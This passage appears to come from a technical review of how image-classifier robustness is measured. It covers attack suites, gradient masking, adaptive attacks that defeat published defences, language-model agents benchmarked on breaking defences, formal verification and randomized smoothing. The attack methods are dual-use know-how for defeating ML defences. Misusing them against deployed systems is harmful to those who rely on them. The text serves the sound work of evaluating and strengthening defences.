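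Before Croce and Hein's study, researchers chose the attacks and settings used to test their own defences, so a high score could mean a strong model or a badly tuned attack. Croce and Hein ran one suite of attacks, with the same settings, on 49 published models without random components. The suite measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for all but one model, and the difference was more than 10 points for 13 of them. For the remaining model, the result was within 0.03 points of that from PGD with 180 restarts, a test that takes far more computation.

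This record made AutoAttack a common benchmark. It needs no tuning, and two laboratories that run it on the same model should get nearly the same number. The public ranking RobustBench adopted it. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that RobustBench also lists the best known accuracy for each model. It does so because other attacks sometimes find further failures. Croce and Hein themselves recommend the suite as a minimum test for new defences. Because the suite is fixed, it cannot adapt to a defence designed to defeat its searches.

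### Searching without access to the model

An attacker who can only submit inputs cannot compute the gradient directly, but may be able to estimate it. In the linear example, raising the input a from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the score from 0.20 to 0.22, so the slope is 2. Estimating a full gradient this way takes about one query per input value, which is 3,072 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 150,528 for a 224 by 224 photograph. Some attacks use fewer queries by assuming that slopes are similar between neighbouring pixels and between successive steps of the search.

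Square Attack does not estimate the gradient. It changes a randomly placed square of pixels, queries the model, and keeps the change if the loss has risen. Its 5,000 queries are enough for only one full gradient estimate on a CIFAR-10 image. Even so, it did at least as well as each of the three gradient-based attacks on all nine MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested. On CIFAR-10 it usually did worse. One well-known model's robust accuracy was 53.10% under Square Attack, compared with 44.04% under the whole suite, so a tester without access to the gradients would have overestimated the model's robustness by nine points.

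Attackers who see only the label have even less information. HopSkipJump, which *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) lists among recent attacks, starts from an image that the model already gets wrong. It repeatedly halves the line between this image and the original to find the boundary where the label changes. Then it submits small random variations of the boundary point, uses their labels to estimate which way the boundary faces, moves in that direction and repeats the halving. The perturbation shrinks with each round.

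An attacker can also search on a substitute model, trained on similar data or on labels collected from the target. The attacker runs a white-box attack on the substitute and submits the resulting inputs to the target. This relies on the early finding that one altered image often fools several networks. The substitute need not be accurate. In the linear example, suppose the substitute's score is 3a − 0.5b − 1. Its slopes differ from the target's but have the same signs, so FGSM on the substitute also moves to (0.4, 0.5), where the target fails. If the substitute had the wrong sign for b, FGSM would move to (0.4, 0.3), where the target's score is 0.1 and its label is still correct.

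A failed substitute attack is weak evidence of robustness, since the substitute may differ from the target model, but a successful one can reveal weaknesses that white-box attacks miss. *Adversarial Examples* reports that networks trained on FGSM examples resisted white-box attacks better than black-box ones, because their gradients had become misleading. RAND-FGSM, an attack designed for such networks, adds a random change to the FGSM step.

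### Comparing the attacks themselves

Researchers who propose a new attack usually report that it beats older ones, but they use different models, budgets and amounts of computation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024; presented at AAAI 2025) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. It allowed each attack at most 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both forward passes, which compute the scores, and backward passes, which compute gradients. It recorded the smallest successful perturbation each attack found, even if the attack program would have returned a later, worse one. For fixed-budget attacks, it searched for the smallest budget at which they succeeded.

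The results give each attack a curve of robust accuracy against budget, which falls faster the better the attack. For each image, the benchmark also takes the smallest perturbation that any attack found, and these together form the best known curve. An attack's optimality compares the two:

optimality = (ρ₀ · ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ₀ · ε₀ − area under the best known curve)

Here ρ₀ is clean accuracy and ε₀ is the budget at which the best known curve reaches zero. Suppose ρ₀ is 0.9 and ε₀ is 0.1, so their product is 0.09. If the area under the best known curve is 0.03 and the area under the attack's curve is 0.036, the optimality is (0.09 − 0.036)/(0.09 − 0.03), or 90%. A score of 100% means that no other attack in the collection found a smaller perturbation for any image, though smaller ones may exist.

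Averages over the five CIFAR-10 models, under the L-infinity norm, show what extra computation buys:

| Attack | Optimality | Forward passes | Backward passes | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 62.9% | 40 | 20 | 7.9 s |
| Basic iterative method | 94.6% | 999 | 989 | 692 s |
| APGD | 97.5% | 775 | 755 | 712 s |
| Carlini–Wagner | 62.5% | 1,321 | 640 | 2,314 s |

Targeted APGD did best, with an optimality of 97.6%, but it took 626 seconds, about 79 times as long as FGSM. Carlini and Wagner's attack did poorly partly because its limit of 2,000 passes had to cover the search for c as well as the minimisation. The attack is inefficient under this norm, but the result doesn't show how it would do with its usual tens of thousands of steps. Under L2, a minimum-norm attack called DDN matched APGD's optimality of 92.9% in 278 seconds instead of 709. None of the attacks that ranked first used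 a fixed step size.

The choice of software sometimes mattered more than the choice of attack. In the L1 test on CIFAR-10, the original APGD program reached an optimality of 90.9%, while the version in ART, a widely used library, reached about 26%. ART defaults to five random starts instead of one, which used up the passes before the search reached small budgets. On ImageNet under L-infinity, the original reached only 39.1%, against 97% for a version in another library whose default loss was DLR instead of cross-entropy. A test report that names only "APGD" therefore leaves out details that can decide the result. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a 2025 summary of this work by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, warns against relying on ready-made attack programs without checking them, especially in safety-critical or regulatory settings.

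Newer attacks are designed to search well in less time. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) describes an attack that starts with cross-entropy, which gives strong gradients early on, and then uses DLR for the main search, with a few stabilising steps in between. On one CIFAR-10 model, a single untargeted run measured a robust accuracy of 67.44% in 275 seconds, while targeted APGD took 1,938 seconds to reach 67.29%. The faster attack therefore missed the equivalent of 15 images in 10,000 but took about a seventh of the time. On 11 other models, the gap was at most 0.7 percentage points.

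### From one budget to a curve

A score at one budget does not reveal how quickly a model fails beyond it. Minimum-norm attacks fill this gap, because one search per image covers all budgets. If dᵢ is the size of the smallest successful perturbation found for image i, or zero if the model misclassifies the unchanged image, the robustness curve is

ρ(ε) = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[ dᵢ > ε ]

If an attack finds failures at distances of 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.09 and 0.15 from five images, measured robust accuracy is 80% at a budget of zero, 60% at 0.03 and 20% at 0.1. The whole curve of measured accuracy against budget is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, just as a single measured score is.

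Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, built suites of attacks to measure this curve. They started from seven minimum-norm attacks, with optional random restarts and target labels. Their procedure begins with an empty suite and repeatedly adds whichever attack, or extra passes for an attack already chosen, gains the most optimality per pass. It stops at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image. The smallest L-infinity suite, for example, spends 3,200 passes on a minimum-norm version of APGD and 800 on another attack. The team used 17 models to choose the suites and 13 others to compare them with AutoAttack. With 12,000 passes the results on those 13 were:

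| Norm | At least as good as AutoAttack over the curve | At least as good at the standard budget | Average robust accuracy at the standard budget, relative to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L-infinity | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

Lower measured robust accuracy means a stronger test. The new suites improve on AutoAttack most under L2, where even the smallest suite matched or beat it at the standard budget on all 13 models. On one ImageNet model, the largest suite lowered the measured robust accuracy from 20.3% to 15.5%. Under L-infinity, the most common norm in this research, AutoAttack remains slightly stronger at the budget at which people use it. The whole-curve comparison somewhat favours the new suites because it measures optimality against the best results from the same pool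 of attacks.

AutoAttack stops working on an image once one of its attacks succeeds, so it needs more passes to test robust models than weak ones. Under L-infinity, it used between 192 and 6,691 passes per image on the 13 models. The new suites have a fixed limit instead, and a tester can begin with 4,000 passes and continue the same run later if the result is close. Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new model early if its curve after 4,000 passes is already below the 12,000-pass curve of an established model, since more passes can only lower it further. This shows only that the new model is worse than the current estimate for the established one, which a stronger attack might also lower.

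When Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack to rank 20 CIFAR-10 models at a range of L2 budgets, 17 models moved by at least five places as the budget changed. Some movement is inevitable, because at very small budgets the order approaches that of clean accuracy. To avoid choosing a budget, the team ranks models by the area under the curve of results across budgets, compared with the area for an ideal model that combines the best result on every image. This method is also arbitrary, because it gives equal weight to budgets that matter in practice and budgets that do not. The team advises users to look at the part of the curve relevant to their own case.

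Their pool also contains only gradient-based attacks. They acknowledge that it does not faithfully test models whose gradients are misleading or do not exist. AutoAttack includes Square Attack for such models.

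## How weak attacks overstate robustness

Gradient-based attacks work only if the gradient leads towards a failure. Gradient masking occurs when a model has adversarial examples within the budget but its gradients do not lead to them. Measured robust accuracy then stays high even if true robust accuracy is zero. Some models develop masking during training. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner studied masking caused by the design of a defence, such as a step that cleans up the image before classification. They call this obfuscated gradients and describe three forms.

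### Three ways to lose the gradient

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defence rounds numbers or causes numerical errors. The earlier two-input model, with the score 2a − b − 0.4, illustrates this. FGSM moved the input from (0.5, 0.4), where the score is 0.2, to (0.4, 0.5), where the score is −0.1 and the label is wrong. If the model rounds its score to two decimals, the score changes only in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. FGSM moves each input by the budget times the sign of the gradient, which is now zero, so it stays at (0.5, 0.4). PGD also stays at its starting point. But the score at (0.4, 0.5) is still −0.1, so the model still fails at the same distance from the original input.

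A tester can still estimate the slope from queries, as some black-box attacks do, but the inputs compared must be far enough apart for the rounded score to change. Raising a by 0.01 is enough, but raising it by 0.001 is too little. Athalye and colleagues introduced another remedy, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It runs the real model to compute the output, but when it computes the gradient, it replaces the step that has no useful gradient with a smooth approximation. In the example, BPDA can ignore the rounding. The gradient is then 2 for a and −1 for b, and FGSM finds the failure again.

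Random gradients arise when a defence changes the image or the network at random on each run. Suppose the average slope in b is −1, but each run adds either 5 or −5 to it with equal probability. A single run gives a slope of 4 or −6, so half of the attack's steps move b the wrong way. The usual remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), averages the gradient over n random draws t₁ to t_n:

∇ₓ E[ f(t(x)) ] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

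Here f is the output the attack is meant to change. With 40 draws, the average slope in the example has the right sign about 87% of the time.

Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as feeding an image through a network many times as a defence. The gradient of the whole computation is the product of the slopes of its steps. Fifty steps with a slope of 0.1 give 10⁻⁵⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, and fifty steps with a slope of 10 give a number too large to represent. The attacker can avoid the long computation by searching only among images that the defence leaves unchanged. If g is the cleaning step, f is the classifier and a function h produces only such images, then g(h(z)) = h(z), and the attacker can adjust z using the gradient of f(h(z)) alone.

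### Nine defences from one conference

To see how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues re-tested all nine defences that claimed white-box robustness without a proof and had been accepted in 2018 by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They left out two defences with certificates, which do not depend on the strength of an attack, and one that claimed only black-box robustness. They used each paper's own threat model, so a successful attack contradicted the paper's claim as stated. On ImageNet, they counted an attack as successful only if the model gave a particular wrong label, chosen at random, because confusing two similar dog breeds may not be a meaningful failure.

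Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of them completely and one partially. Four cases show how far the accuracy fell:

| Defence | Form of masking | Claimed robust accuracy | After re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding the image from patches or remaining pixels (ImageNet) | Shattered and random | Over 60% | 0% |
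| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves an image towards more probable ones (CIFAR-10) | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

The paper that introduced the resizing defence tested it against a small, fixed set of random patterns and called an attack on the full range "computationally impossible". EOT made that attack practical. It reduced accuracy to zero, even when an attack counted as successful only if the model misclassified the image in all ten runs.

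Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of bits, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers combined it with adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples generated during training. Under a stronger attack, the combination's accuracy fell to 30%, while adversarial training alone reached about 50%. The attack that supplied the training examples was too weak, so the model never learned to resist stronger ones. A weak attack can therefore make a model less robust when used in training, as well as inflate its score in testing.

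The attack partly succeeded against a defence for MNIST digits, working on 45% of images. The remaining two papers used forms of adversarial training, and the re-test did not refute either paper's claim. One defence retained 47% accuracy against perturbations of up to about 8/255. The other paper had claimed only 16% accuracy at about half that limit, because its developers had already tested the defence with a strong attack.

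### Thirteen defences that should have known better

After 2018, developers increasingly tested their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence once its design is final. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of papers with such tests rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-tested thirteen defences from three leading conferences, twelve for image classifiers and one for speech recognition, choosing each to illustrate a different idea. Ten of the thirteen papers had included some adaptive test.

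The team got around all thirteen. Researchers behind twelve of the defences replied and confirmed the findings. The selection was not a random sample, but the team made it before running the attacks and reported every result. Five of the CIFAR-10 results, all under the L-infinity norm, show different faults in the original tests:

| Defence | Budget | Claimed | After re-test | Fault in the original test |
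|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% | No attacks that query the model directly |
| Ensemble diversity | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% | Too few and too small steps |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 8/255 | About 50% | 32% | No averaging over the defence's randomness |
| Mixup inference | 8/255 | About 57% | 43.9% | Averaging of finished perturbations instead of gradients |
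| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 8/255 | 55% | 37% | A loss function that did not match the goal |

Breaking ensemble diversity, a defense that trains several networks to make different errors, took hardly any new ideas. The original evaluation used ten steps of PGD. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250, after which more steps made no difference. Running the attack three times per image lowered it to 7%. A different type of attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original, lowered it to 5%, and repeating that attack lowered it to zero. The original paper listed several attacks, but three were closely related and shared the same weakness.

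The fault in the original test of asymmetrical adversarial training was harder to see. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected this defence to survive, since its developers "seemed to have done everything right". The defence uses one detector per class and returns the class whose detector gives the highest score. The original attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes, but it could do so by raising every detector's score equally, which leaves the label unchanged. Even a perfect search might therefore not produce an error. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong class at a time and raised its score relative to the others.

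In the mixup case, the underlying model was 42.5% accurate without the defence, so the apparent gain of about 15 points shrank to 1.4. ME-Net did worse than adversarial training alone, which exceeded 40% on the same type of network.

Many developers had tested their own defence with an unmodified copy of an adaptive attack that defeated an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues argue that this cannot work in general, because for any given attack someone can build a defence that stops it but is still not robust. The same applies to fixed suites of attacks such as AutoAttack, which had covered four of the thirteen defences. On two of those four, it succeeded only partially, while the hand-built attacks succeeded completely.

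### One defence from claim to correction

A defence published in 2019 used error-correcting codes, which let a receiver recover a message even if some bits are wrong. Each class had its own string of bits, and a separate network predicted each bit. The system returned the class whose string was closest to the predictions. An attacker would have to fool several networks at once. The developers hoped few perturbations could do this, because each network had learned a different task. They reported 57% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255).

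The developers reported almost 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey. No classifier can tell identical images apart, so true robust accuracy across the ten classes could not exceed 10%. The developers took the decline in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence against gradient masking, but Tramèr and colleagues concluded the opposite because accuracy had not fallen far enough.

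The team found the cause in the code. Each network's output went through a function that mapped it to the range from 0 to 1, then through a logarithm, then through further exponentials and logarithms. Some of these operations cancel out mathematically, but in computer arithmetic they produced unreliable gradients. The team removed the mapping function and the extra logarithm and switched to the margin loss from Carlini and Wagner's attack, which reduced accuracy to below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong labels in turn, ran every search five times and counted a success at any step of a search. This brought accuracy under 5%.

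Coding errors of this sort still occur. Gwern.net's *'adversarial examples' directory* lists Carlini's 2024 paper on the Sabre defence, "Fixing 1 Line of Code Breaks Sabre".

### Warning signs and what they miss

Several comparisons can expose a weak test without a new attack. Athalye and colleagues, for example, look for results that should be impossible if the attack's search works properly.

A one-step attack should not succeed more often than an iterative one, since the iterative attack can take many steps in the same space. If it does, the iterative attack has probably got stuck. But comparing the two doesn't help when both fail for the same reason. With the rounded score above, FGSM and PGD both get a gradient of zero, so both make the model look perfectly robust.

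Black-box attacks should not beat white-box attacks, because a white-box attacker has the same information and more. Thermometer encoding failed this check in its developers' own tests, where adversarial examples made on a substitute model lowered its accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack lowered it only to 80%. But the check works only if the black-box attack is strong. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best substitute-model attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely refute a claim of 50% accuracy or less under attack. Attacks that query the model directly tend to do badly against randomised defences, which may explain why ME-Net seemed to resist them.

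With an unlimited budget, an attacker can replace the image entirely, so accuracy should reach zero. If it doesn't, the attack is not working properly, as with the error-correcting codes. Reaching zero does not prove the attack is strong, because even a poor search can find the many failures at huge budgets and still miss the rare ones at the budget for which robustness is claimed. For the same reason, an accuracy curve that falls steadily as the budget grows does not rule out a weak attack.

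Random sampling should not find failures that a gradient search misses. In the two-input example with rounding, about 7% of the allowed points are failures, so a few dozen random trials would expose the problem. On images, random trials rarely find the harmful direction, so this check usually finds nothing. Random trials can also find failures for another reason. Tramèr and colleagues reduced one MNIST defence to below 50% accuracy with a few thousand random perturbations, then found that the defence was so random that it misclassified unchanged images 5% to 10% of the time, which means that submitting the same image repeatedly would have been enough to cause an error.

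Some faults lie in the attack program. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) reports that the PGD programs in the four most-used attack libraries returned the last point of the search, even when the model classified that point correctly and had misclassified an earlier one. The paper proposes an indicator that equals 1 for an image when this happens and 0 otherwise. The tester can fix the fault by keeping the earlier point. But the indicator is also 0 when the search never finds a misclassified point, so it can't distinguish a weak search from a robust input.

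A defence can fail even when its evaluation shows no clear warning signs. One detector of adversarial examples added random noise to each input and rejected those whose scores shifted too much. Its developers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues saw no obvious red flags in the evaluation, partly because it reported so few numbers. Standard attacks produce inputs that are either unusually close to the decision boundary or classified with unusually high confidence, and the detector could recognise both. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image so that its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. By also averaging over the noise, they fooled the classifier every time without triggering the detector.

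In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues turn such advice into a checklist but call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They warn that following it without thinking about the particular defence is likely to do harm. Passing every check rules out some known explanations for a high score, but the defence still needs to be tested with an adaptive attack by someone who understands it and wants to break it.

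### Letting language models run the re-test

Adaptive attacks take skilled labour, much of it ordinary programming. Carlini and colleagues report that the 2018 team spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents, which can write and run code and react to the results, could take over this work.

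AutoAdvExBench tests whether AI agents can break image defences. A search of more than 600,000 papers yielded 211 distinct defences with public code, but most of the code still would not run after a few hours of work. The benchmark contains 51 working implementations from 46 papers, along with 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse. An agent receives the defence's code, a working version of the model, 1,000 images and a budget, and has to return altered images. It succeeds if the model's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

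General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. The team therefore built an agent that works through four stages. Its best model on research code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got this far on the 51 implementations:

| Stage | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and obtain probabilities | 31 |
| Make the computation differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a working one-step attack | 13 |
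| Carry out a working iterative attack | 11 |

The agents failed most often at the first stage, before any attack had begun. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Masked gradients caused trouble later. In one case, the agent replaced a step that had no gradient with a made-up one that added up the pixels, which gave the attack a useless direction. When a gradient existed but did not help the attack, the agent never found the remedy.

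Results on the course exercises poorly predicted results on real research code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real implementations. In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, published later in 2025, Claude Opus 4 broke only slightly more of the exercises (79%) but 30% of the real implementations. A combination of several agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real implementations. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures probably understate what current agents can do.

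Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Their argument was about tools that apply a fixed method to every defence, so it only partly applies to an agent that reads each defence's code and writes a new attack for it. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defence in the first version of the benchmark. A developer could run such an agent before publishing a claim, and an outside tester could run it on many claims at once. However, the benchmark's success criterion is looser than a proper re-test. An agent that lowers accuracy from 90% to 44% passes, even if a better attack would lower it to zero. Carlini, Rando and colleagues also warn against treating a success as a final verdict on the defence, because they may have run some defences with poor settings or in simplified form.

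## Proofs and probability estimates of robustness

A proof of robustness shows that no perturbation within the budget changes the label. A random test estimates how often perturbations from a stated source, such as sensor noise, change it. Neither method depends on a search for the worst perturbation.

### Bounds for a small network

Programs that prove robustness, called verifiers, compute the range of values that each part of a network can take when the input varies within the budget. Take a network with two inputs, a and b, and a layer of two ReLU units. A ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise:

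h₁ = max(0, a − b)

h₂ = max(0, a + b − 0.5)

score = h₂ − h₁

The model labels an input correctly when the score is positive. At a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, the units return 0.1 and 0.4, so the score is 0.3 and the label is correct. If each input can change by up to 0.1, a can range from 0.4 to 0.6 and b from 0.3 to 0.5.

Interval bound propagation passes these ranges through the network one step at a time. For a weighted sum, the new range is centered on the sum's value at the original input and extends on either side by the budget times the sum of the weights' absolute values. For a − b, the range is 0.1 ± 0.2. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of the range with zero.

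| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| a − b | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| h₁ | 0 | 0.3 |
| a + b − 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| h₂ | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| score | −0.1 | 0.6 |

The lower bound is negative, so this method cannot rule out a failure. But no failure exists, because the score never falls below 0.1 within the budget. The bound is too low because the method combines the lowest h₂, which requires a = 0.4, with the highest h₁, which requires a = 0.6. With a smaller budget of 0.05, the lower bound is 0.1 and the proof succeeds.

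Linear bound propagation, which the best current verifiers use, keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. Since a − b lies between −0.1 and 0.3, h₁ stays on or below the straight line that runs from 0 at one end to 0.3 at the other, which means h₁ ≤ 0.75(a − b) + 0.075. The other unit is always positive here, so it equals a + b − 0.5. Together they give

score ≥ (a + b − 0.5) − 0.75(a − b) − 0.075 = 0.25a + 1.75b − 0.575

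The right-hand side is smallest at a = 0.4 and b = 0.3, where it is 0.05. That is above zero, so no perturbation within the budget of 0.1 changes the label. For a model with many labels, the verifier repeats this check on the correct label's lead over each other label.

### How complete verifiers split the problem

At a budget of 0.12, the linear bound also falls below zero, to −0.01. A verifier can then split the problem into the two states of h₁ and check each separately. If a ≥ b, the score is exactly 2b − 0.5, which is at least 0.06 because b is at least 0.28. If a < b, h₁ is zero and the score is a + b − 0.5, which is at least 0.16. The score is positive in both cases, which completes the proof. In this example, interval bounds prove robustness for budgets below 0.075, linear bounds below about 0.117, and splitting below 0.15, the true distance to failure. At 0.16, the verifier would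 find a counterexample such as (0.5, 0.24), where the score is −0.02.

Researchers call this procedure branch and bound. A verifier that uses it can be complete, which means that with enough time it always finds a proof or a counterexample. This can take a long time, since 50 units that can each be on or off allow more than 10¹⁵ combinations. Verifiers avoid checking most of them by computing a bound for each case and splitting further only where the bound is negative. For networks with few inputs, some verifiers split the input ranges instead. Halving five ranges gives 32 smaller problems, but halving all 3,072 ranges of a CIFAR-10 image would give 2³⁰⁷².

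### The 2026 competition

Developers of verifiers have compared their programs every year since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools on 3,373 tasks in the main track. Each task consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs, a condition on the output and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, and a wrong answer lost 150.

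The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 tasks (94%), 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 without a penalty, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent. A deliberately minimal tool that runs PGD and then linear bounds, without splitting, solved 1,551.

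The winner's results on five groups of tasks show that size alone does not determine difficulty:

| Network | Parameters | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu), five inputs | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers for CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Residual networks for CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Residual network for TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
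| VGG-16 for ImageNet | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The largest network was one of the easiest to verify, but some of its 18 tasks allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers are tiny and their perturbation budget is only 1/255, but their internal operations are harder to bound than ReLUs. The transformer and residual-network tasks exclude images that a simple method could already prove robust, so their rates describe hard cases.

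How long a verifier takes also depends on how the network is written. One group of tasks uses a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more units that could be either on or off. The rewritten network is exactly as robust as the original but harder to verify, so a timeout is not evidence of a weakness.

Results also depend on the tools' settings. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, note that participants chose their tools' parameters before the final test sets became public. The 2026 organisers still aim to reduce tuning, so an ordinary user may get worse results than these experts did.

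Robustness is easier to prove for models trained with proofs in mind. Certified training penalises a network if its computed bounds allow a wrong label. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained this way. α,β-CROWN tested each one on 10,000 images, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. For one CIFAR-10 model at the usual budget of 8/255, it proved 35.49% of the images robust and ran out of time on 1.34%. It settled all the others, so the model's true robust accuracy lies between 35.49% and 36.83%. The model's clean accuracy is only 57.19%, while Bartoldson and colleagues' best model had a robust accuracy of 73.71% under attack at the same budget. The attack result is only an upper bound, but developers who want a proof currently seem to have to accept a much less accurate model.

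For a wider network at 2/255, the verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of the images, which leaves a range from 60.28% to 74.61%. Those 1,433 timeouts alone would take more than 16 days of computing if run one after another.

### Errors in the verifier

A counterexample is easy to check, but a claimed proof can be trusted only if the verifier is correct. The competition accepts a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 tasks, whereas the overall winner proved 123. ACT received the top score for these tasks, although it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. The designers had removed most images with known adversarial examples, and they warn that the remaining tasks may not expose faulty verifiers. The competition therefore offers little evidence that ACT's 77 additional proofs are correct.

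Other tasks contain counterexamples that the designers planted where PGD is unlikely to find them. The winner received its only penalty on these tasks, and NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, received eight. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

Rounding is another source of doubt, because many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its results and different software may round differently. The organisers fixed one software version for checking counterexamples, but they concede that borderline cases can still change with the details of the computation. A proof with a tiny margin may therefore not hold for the model as it runs in practice.

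### Certificates from distances

Some classifiers allow a proof without any case splitting. A nearest-prototype classifier stores a few typical examples of each class and returns the class of the closest one. Suppose an input is at distance 3 from the closest prototype of the correct class and 5 from the closest prototype of any other class. Moving the input by t raises the first distance to at most 3 + t and lowers the second to no less than 5 − t. The label therefore cannot change if t is less than 1, which is half the difference between the two original distances.

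Image classifiers usually need a deep network to turn pixels into more useful features, and that network may stretch small changes. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, prove that if the network stretches distances near the input by at most a factor of L, a safe distance of ε in the feature space becomes ε/L in the original input. With L = 4, the safe distance of 1 shrinks to 0.25. Finding the exact factor is NP-hard even for two-layer networks.

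Khan and colleagues trained their networks to stretch distances by only a small factor, adding random noise to training images and penalising any excessive stretching they observed. On MNIST, their combined model kept about 52.9% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.20, while the models without this training failed almost completely. They call the result "empirical rather than certified" because the network may stretch distances more at points they did not sample.

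### Randomized smoothing

Sampling can produce a certificate if the quantity to be bounded is itself a probability. Randomized smoothing uses this idea. It needs only the model's outputs, so it also works for networks too large for a verifier. It starts with an ordinary classifier f and builds a new one, g, that returns the label f gives most often when someone adds random noise to the input:

g(x) = the label c with the largest P[ f(x + η) = c ], where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

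The formula means that every input value receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

Suppose f returns label A on a share p of the noisy copies of x, where p is more than one half. An attacker now shifts x by δ. The share can fall furthest if f separates A from the other labels by a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with the attacker pushing straight towards it. A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, shows that no other arrangement with the same p loses more. In this worst case, only the noise along δ matters, and it has standard deviation σ. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, the boundary must lie at a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from x. The shift brings it closer by ‖δ‖₂, so

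P[ f(x + δ + η) = A ] ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

Label A keeps its majority as long as the right-hand side is above one half, which holds whenever

‖δ‖₂ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee for Gaussian noise, so the share p alone cannot justify a larger radius. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the certified radius is about 0.58. The noise itself is much longer, with a typical L2 length of 0.25 × √3,072, or about 13.9, on a CIFAR-10 image. But its direction is random, and only its small component along δ matters for the guarantee.

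The tester does not know p exactly, so they use a lower confidence limit estimated from samples. If all n samples return A and the tester accepts an error rate of α, that limit is α^(1/n). With 100,000 samples and an error rate of 0.1%, the limit is about 0.99993, so for σ = 0.25 the radius cannot exceed about 0.95, however robust the model is. A million samples would raise the maximum only to about 1.09.

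More noise increases the radius for a given p but also makes the images harder to classify. If doubling σ to 0.5 reduced p from 0.99 to 0.85, the radius would fall from 0.58 to 0.52. Cohen and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5, when no other certified defence worked at that scale. The method requires a lot of computation, since taking 100,000 samples for each of 10,000 test images means running the model a billion times.

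### What a certificate leaves out

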